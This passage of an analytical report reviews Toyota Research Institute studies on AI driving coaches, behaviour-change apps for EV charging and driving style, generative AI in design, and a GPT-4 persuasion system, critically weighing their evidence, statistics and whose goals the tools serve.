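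To test the teaching, the researchers randomly assigned the other 30 participants to five minutes of either self-practice or coaching. During coaching, the driver had full control of the recommended skill while the machine supplied 80% of the other two controls. Someone working on the throttle, for example, could concentrate on it while the machine did most of the steering and braking.

In unassisted laps afterward, coached drivers were 29 seconds faster than at the start, and self-taught drivers were 11 seconds faster. The coached group also drove more smoothly, and its lane crossings fell by an average of 33.5 per trial, compared with 3.4 for the self-taught group. These three differences were statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of laps finished within the three-minute limit, the distance covered, consistency between laps, or closeness to the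 expert's path. Lap times count only finished laps, so the 29-second figure excludes drivers who were still failing to finish a lap.

The control group had no assistance in those five minutes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the right skill from the effect of assisted practice. Adding a group that practiced a randomly chosen skill with the same assistance would separate the two.

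Participants found skill-focused practice significantly more challenging than the strong assistance they had tried earlier, but no more helpful. One person who had worked on steering noticed no improvement during practice but was sure of it in the laps that followed. If a carmaker tuned a commercial version of the coach to please drivers in the moment, it might remove the parts that teach them.

### Imitating a coach's words

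Human driving coaches teach mostly by talking. TRI has tried to automate this with imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce an expert's recorded actions, in this case a coach's instructions. The main obstacle is that recordings of lessons are scarce, although recordings of people driving without a coach are plentiful.

In *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning*, Gopinath, Cui and colleagues (2024) recorded a professional instructor teaching 14 students in a real car at Thunderhill, about seven hours in all, and sorted the instructions into categories such as braking, accelerating and moving left. Their model uses the last four seconds of driving to predict which categories the instructor will use in the next four. It also predicts the car's path and measures of the driver's skill, which it can learn from any recording of someone driving, even without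 a coach.

The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's instructions that match the coach's, and recall is the share of the coach's instructions that the model also gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a coach calls for braking ten times, and the model does so eight times, six of which match the coach's calls, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. The reported scores average F1 over all the categories, with more weight on the common ones.

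The extra tasks raised F1 from 75.8% to 77.8%, while weighted random guessing scored 24.3%. The model clearly learned what this instructor tended to say and when. It is less certain that the extra tasks helped, because the full model did slightly better with half of the lesson data (78.9%) than with all of it, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise.

F1 measures how closely a model agrees with the coach, not whether drivers learn. If the coach's advice didn't work, a model that matched it perfectly wouldn't help drivers learn either. A model could also give good advice and score badly, since there is often more than one useful thing to say before a corner.

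The same team tested learning in a small pilot. Seven people drove a simulator with spoken instructions from the model, and eight drove without them. Both groups then drove two laps without instructions. The coached group stayed within the track limits better, but was only marginally faster in the final laps. The researchers also ran the model in a real Lexus on a track, which showed that it ran fast enough to keep up with the car.

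*SimCoachCorpus* (Sumner, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of lessons, in which 29 people each drove a simulator for about ninety minutes. Fifteen had one-on-one lessons from a professional coach, who spoke 20,938 sentences during the drives. The other 14 practiced alone. Comparing the two groups shows how much the coaching helped, which matters because a good imitation of a coach should not be expected to teach much better than the coach. The table compares laps that both groups drove without coaching.

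| Measure | Coached, start | Coached, end | Self-taught, start | Self-taught, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time (seconds) | 145.0 | 100.0 | 125.0 | 96.4 |
| Time off the track (%) | 11.5 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Distance from racing line (meters) | 2.50 | 2.32 | 2.97 | 2.92 |

Coached drivers cut their lap times by a larger percentage, a result Sumner and colleagues emphasize, but they had more time to gain because they started 20 seconds slower than the self-taught group, and they still finished 3.6 seconds slower. The coach's influence is easier to see in how they drove. Both groups got faster, but only the self-taught drivers spent more time off the track as they did. The coached drivers' improvement is the better kind for road safety. They also reported having more fun.

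The coach said less as the laps went on, much as the Michigan system gradually reduced its torque. A model given only the last few seconds cannot adapt to a student's progress in this way. *Spatio-Temporal Retrieval-based Priors for Adaptive Computational Teaching in Driving* (Gopinath, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, for each new moment, retrieves the seven earlier moments with the same student that are most similar in track position, speed and distance from the racing line. It then takes into account how the student drove and what the coach said at those moments.

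On recordings of the 15 coached students, retrieval raised F1 from 0.701 to 0.728. Seven randomly chosen moments gave 0.711, and full recordings of past laps gave 0.723. Most of the improvement therefore came from having relevant history in some form. The main advantage of retrieval over full laps was training time, which was about 16 times as long with full laps. All these figures average the best score from each training run, which inflates the results for every version of the model.

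The researchers did not test the new model with learners. In a live lesson, the history would contain the model's own instructions instead of a human coach's, so an early mistake could influence later advice.

### From the track to the road

All of this work took place in simulators or on closed courses, and most of it taught racing. TRI hopes the skills will also make people safer on ordinary roads. TRI's *AI-Powered Research Aims to Improve Driving Safety* (2024) describes drifting as "a skill transferable to recovering from a slide on snow or ice". But that announcement was about two cars that drifted in tandem by themselves, so it is evidence about automation rather than about what human drivers learn.

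TRI has studied how people learn to drift, which is frightening to practice because a car on a normal surface must be going fast before it slides. In *Gliding on Simulated Ice*, Yasuda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) used a vehicle that imitates a slippery surface, so that learners could slide at lower speeds and have more time to react. One group trained only with higher grip, while the other started with lower grip and then moved to higher grip. According to the paper, the second group slid farther in the retention session and reported more motivation.

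This is good evidence that skill learned on simulated ice carries over to a surface with more grip. It is weaker evidence of a benefit to road safety, because the measure of success was how far people could keep a slide going, while a driver who hits ice on a highway wants the slide to end. Both tasks require countersteering, but the highway driver must also react to a surprise, and might have avoided the slide by slowing down earlier.

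Shen and colleagues cite research on driver training to support their claim that advanced driving skills can improve everyday safety. One of the studies, *Effects of higher-order driving skill training* (Isler, Starkey and Sheppard, 2011), gives only partial support for teaching car handling, which is what Cyber Racing Coach and Z-COACH teach. Young drivers who took handling lessons improved their steering and choice of speed on the road, but not their hazard perception or their attitudes to risk. Those who took lessons in hazard perception and self-awareness improved in these areas and became less confident.

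Better car-handling skills can also make drivers more willing to take risks. In *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (1974), Williams and O'Neill found that racing drivers had more crashes and speeding violations on public roads than other drivers. Racing may not have caused this, since people who take up racing may already drive more or like speed more. But the study does show that highly skilled drivers aren't necessarily safe drivers.

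Evidence on driver training in general is also discouraging. A systematic review by Ker and colleagues, *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (2003), found no evidence that teaching licensed drivers prevented crashes or injuries. Many of the programs were remedial courses for drivers with bad records, so the review is not a direct test of coaching like TRI's. Unlike a short course, an AI coach could also stay with a driver for years and comment on ordinary trips. It could teach people to leave more space or slow down before a blind corner, habits that probably prevent more crashes than countersteering does.

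Finding out whether coaching reduces crashes would take a much larger trial than any described here. The IIHS study found that human drivers crash about four times per million miles, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would crash about once every 20 years. To detect a 20% reduction reliably, researchers would need to follow roughly 7,000 coached drivers and 7,000 uncoached ones for a year. A carmaker of Toyota's size could run such a trial, which few university laboratories could manage.

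## AI tools for human decisions and behavior

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) launched Machine Assisted Cognition (MAC) in March 2020, mainly to help Toyota's own employees. MAC would build AI tools to understand and predict how people make decisions. Eric Krotkov, then TRI's chief science officer, called the goal a "human amplification system for Toyota", in which people and machines would together make better and faster predictions, forecasts and business decisions. The team planned to begin with problems common to many parts of the business, then adapt its tools for sales, product planning, engineering and research. TRI also said it was essential to respect transparency and privacy when collecting and using data.

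By February 2023, the work had been renamed Human-Centered AI (HCAI), which Robotics 24/7's *Toyota Research Institute Provides a Peek Into Its Work* listed among TRI's five research areas. By then, HCAI was also studying drivers' decisions, such as whether to buy an electric car. Toyota and its sales forecasters both want accurate forecasts, but drivers may not share Toyota's aims.

HCAI now has two main lines of work. One tries to predict and encourage low-carbon behavior. Its purpose is "accelerating and scaling behavior change technologies", according to a Toyota Research Institute internship notice. The other, Future Product Innovation, is closer to MAC's original purpose. The team studies what consumers want, how people come up with ideas, and how AI can help designers, engineers and strategists work together, according to the institute's job notice *Research Scientist, Future Product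 Innovation*.

### Reminders to charge

A plug-in hybrid can make short trips on battery power, but only if its owner plugs it in. Otherwise it burns gasoline while carrying a heavy battery. HCAI built a prototype phone app, ChargeMinder, to encourage better charging habits. The app can time its reminders using data from the car and information about charging locations. It also includes quizzes, encouraging messages, and streaks, which count how long a driver has kept up a habit.

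*Behavioral Science Can Unlock More Carbon Reductions from Electric Vehicles* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports the results of two trials of an app. In the United States, the app increased charging by 10% among drivers of plug-in hybrids. In Japan, where the trial also included fully electric cars, it increased charging during peak hours for renewable energy by 59%, or nearly 30 minutes per car per day. That implies a rise from roughly 50 minutes to 80.

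Each trial had about 100 paid volunteers and lasted five weeks, according to InsideEVs' *Toyota Says It Found The Key To Convince PHEV Owners*. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive notifications or not, so the two groups should have differed only by chance at the start. The trials measured what people did with their own cars, which is better evidence than a survey asking what they would do.

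The announcement gives no margins of error and doesn't specify whether the 10% increase in charging was in sessions, hours or energy. With only about 50 people in each group, a 10% difference could easily be due to chance. TRI also reports that satisfaction with the car rose by 16 percentage points among the US drivers, to 100%, which is a change of about eight people in a group of 50.

The trials also can't show which part of the app worked, because it combined more than a dozen techniques. TRI says well-timed reminders were up to 50% more effective than generic ones in laboratory studies. But the control group in the trials got no notifications, so an ordinary phone alarm might have worked as well as ChargeMinder.

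Reminders probably have some benefit. *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type* (Peper, 2022) describes four experiments on remembering to do something later. Reminders helped more when people had more to remember. In the last experiment, reminders worked only if they named both the cue and the action, as in "when you park at home, plug in the car".

Even if the Japanese result is right, its effect on emissions may be small. Filipowicz, Bravo and colleagues (2023) provide figures for a rough estimate in *Promoting Sustainable Charging Through User Interface Interventions*. They asked 1,001 US drivers to imagine owning an electric car and choose between charging immediately and an "Eco Charge" that used cleaner electricity but took up to five hours longer. The drivers chose Eco Charge 70% of the time, though less often as the wait grew. They would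 probably choose it less often in real life, because they would actually have to wait.

In half the trials, the screen also showed how much carbon dioxide (CO2) the cleaner option would save:

CO2 saved = energy needed × 0.97 pounds per kilowatt-hour × 22%

A battery at 15% needed 73.1 kilowatt-hours, so the estimated saving was about 15.6 pounds. That estimate is too high because it applies the 22% gap, which is typical between the dirtiest and cleanest hours of the day on US grids, to a charge that would take 11 hours.

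A 59% change in behavior can still reduce emissions only slightly. At the study's charging speed of 6.6 kilowatts, moving half an hour of charging a day would save about 0.7 pounds of CO2, roughly what a gasoline car emits in a mile. Japan's grid is different, and the saving would be larger if the solar power would otherwise go to waste.

### Showing drivers another version of their trip

Toyota Research Institute's *EV Life* (2022) describes an earlier HCAI app meant to influence which car people drive. The app records a person's trips in their current car and shows what the same trips would have been like in an electric one (a counterfactual), including the cost, the emissions and where the driver could have charged. This could help someone who assumes that an electric car wouldn't suit them but has never checked. The app was also a platform for testing messages meant to change people's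 beliefs.

HCAI researchers reused its architecture for an app about driving style. *DriveStats* (Lee-Kan, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day test of the app. The phone detects a car trip from changes in location and motion, then estimates the distance. The app uses the distance and the type of car to estimate the fuel cost and emissions, then estimates what gentler driving or the car's eco mode could have saved. It assumes savings of 17.5% on trips under 5 miles and 3.9% on trips over 15 miles, with a sliding scale in between.

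For a 10-mile trip, the assumed saving is 10.7%. If the car gets 25 miles per gallon and gasoline costs $3.85 a gallon, the trip costs $1.54 and the driver could have saved about 16 cents. The app would also show a possible saving of about 0.4 kilograms of CO2. The app adds up these figures across trips and sets the previous three days' total as a target. Drivers who exceed it see the message "You drove more than last period, try again when the current period resets."

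Thirty-six US drivers agreed to take part for $200 each, and 27 finished. Lee-Kan and colleagues recorded how long the drivers looked at each screen and asked them to keep video diaries. In before-and-after surveys, the drivers rated how useful, pleasant and relevant they found the information on a scale from −3 to +3.

People looked at the cost screen longer than the carbon screen, and by the end they thought about fuel savings more often (up 0.58 points, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.06). Their wish not to know about possible carbon savings also rose, by 0.94 points (0.34 to 1.53). Lee-Kan and colleagues suggest that the figures made people feel guilty or pressured.

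The diaries were more encouraging. Many people grew more curious about their emissions, and some started using eco mode. One person began to reconsider making some trips. But another complained that the app seemed to be telling them they drove too much, and several wanted to know whether a given amount of CO2 was good or bad.

The study had no control group, so some of these changes might have come from being paid to think about driving for ten days. The app also couldn't measure whether anyone drove more gently. It estimated potential savings from trip length, so the study can't show that anyone used less fuel.

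DriveStats protected privacy by keeping trip data on the phone and letting users delete any trip. Participants had to copy and paste their usage logs to send them to the researchers. So at least some personalized feedback doesn't require a carmaker to collect data on where its customers go.

### Generative AI and new product ideas

Future Product Innovation is interested in using generative AI, which produces text or images on request, to help people invent things. TRI has funded and collaborated on Carnegie Mellon University research into AI as a creative partner. According to Toyota Research Institute's *Is AI rewiring our minds?*, The Washington Post featured this work in an article about the "cognitive cost of chatbots".

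Outside TRI, *AIdeation* (2025) tested an AI system for concept designers, who develop the look of places for games and films. Sixteen professionals worked both with the system and in their usual way. They preferred the system for creativity (p = 0.001), found it more efficient for producing varied ideas (p = 0.003) and enjoyed it more (p = 0.005), while the quality of the ideas was comparable. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't show how large they were. More persuasively, two design studios kept using the system on commercial projects after a field study ended.

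In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and also concluded that generative AI can support human creativity rather than replace it. They considered the diversity of people's ideas separately from their creativity. A carmaker needs ideas that are both creative and varied. If all its planners consult the same model, each may come up with a better idea, but the company may end up with fewer different ones.

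A tool can also amplify one person by replacing another. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), 62 people thought of unusual uses for objects, a standard test of creativity. Their ideas were about as original when they worked with GPT-4 as when they worked with another person. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. A designer may welcome such a partner, but the colleague who used to brainstorm with them may not benefit.

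Relying on the tool could also weaken the designer's skills. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had trouble with math problems after losing access to an AI assistant. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) concludes that handing thinking over to AI can impede learning and erode skills, but that the risk depends on how people use it. Researchers could check for skill loss in product design with retention tests like those in the driving studies.

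### Whose goals the tools serve

The conflict between amplification and persuasion is clearest in an HCAI project that used a chatbot to make people like electric cars more. Namikoshi, Shamma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles*, built a system that chooses two themes from a list of eight, such as economic benefits, American-made products and status. It chooses them according to the listener's age and gender, and GPT-4 then writes a one-sentence message around them. The system asks people to rate their preference for electric cars from 0 to 100 before and after the message, and its reward depends only on the change:

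reward = (change in preference + 100) / 200

The reward formula doesn't include the listener's interests or whether the message is true, so persuading someone with a long commute and nowhere to charge counts as a success. The chatbot system is designed to learn what a person cares about in order to change what they want, whereas Dream2Assist, TRI's racing assistant, is designed to infer what a driver wants and help them get it.

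GPT-4 wrote the messages and also played the listeners, so the experiment did not test persuasion on real people. The listeners' average preference rose by 3.0 points when GPT-4 wrote without assigned themes, 3.4 points when the system chose the themes, and 3.6 points when the themes were random. Differences this small could be due to chance, given that the experiment had 1,000 steps and individual changes varied by more than 11 points.

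The system had little opportunity to learn. It chose the pair of themes with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of steps so far and n is how often the system has tried that pair on that demographic group. The second term is a bonus for trying combinations it has rarely tried. With 28 possible pairs and four groups, the system had tried each combination about nine times on average after 1,000 steps, which makes the bonus about 1.2. A message that raised preference by an extra 10 points would add only 0.05 to the reward. The bonus was so much larger than this that the system was still choosing almost at random.

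The simulated listeners also predicted real people's responses poorly. When the team gave them messages that an earlier study had tested on people, the correlation between the average effects on simulated and real listeners was only 0.22. Training on simulated people could therefore miss a backlash among real ones. Namikoshi and colleagues point out that the message that works best on average can strengthen opposition in some groups.

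ChargeMinder is much gentler and closer to a nudge, which *AI as Extraherics* (2024) defines as subtle encouragement that doesn't prevent people from choosing otherwise. Supporters of nudges usually argue that people often fail to do what they intend, and that an app has to present choices in some way, so it may as well present them helpfully. Critics usually object that the designer picks the direction, often without the user noticing, and that a company may pick one that suits the company.

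The division doesn't seem to have published a full answer to this objection. The closest is Pratt's remark in Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota wants to change drivers' EV charging behavior* that nagging is useless but people often choose to set their own reminders. This is a good defense of reminders that people choose, but people who set their own reminders also decide what they are for. In the ChargeMinder trials, TRI chose the goals, which were more charging in the United States and more daytime charging in Japan.

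Users and TRI may share a goal. In *Toyota Wants To Change Your Behavior With Technology* (2025), Collins, a car journalist with high energy bills, worries a little about what Toyota might study but would happily use an app that explained when to charge and how much it would save. But if electricity is cheapest overnight, following a reminder to charge on midday solar power would raise Collins's bills. An app that let drivers choose between lower bills, lower emissions and a longer-lasting battery could more accurately be described as amplifying their decisions.

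Accurate information about a person's own situation is also easier to defend than a message designed to persuade. *Overcoming psychological barriers to electric vehicle adoption* describes research in which car owners underestimated how well an electric car would meet their needs. Telling them how well one would meet those needs made them willing to pay more for an electric car, and the effect was larger for people with higher transport costs, who stood to save more. EV Life's comparisons could work the same way.

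That defense depends on accurate numbers, and HCAI's estimates have tended to favor the greener choice. The charging study based its savings estimate on the gap between the dirtiest and cleanest hours. DriveStats used 17.5% for short trips, although its source gave a range of 7% to 17.5% for city driving. Showing the range would be more consistent with the transparency TRI promised in 2020, even if it persuaded fewer people.
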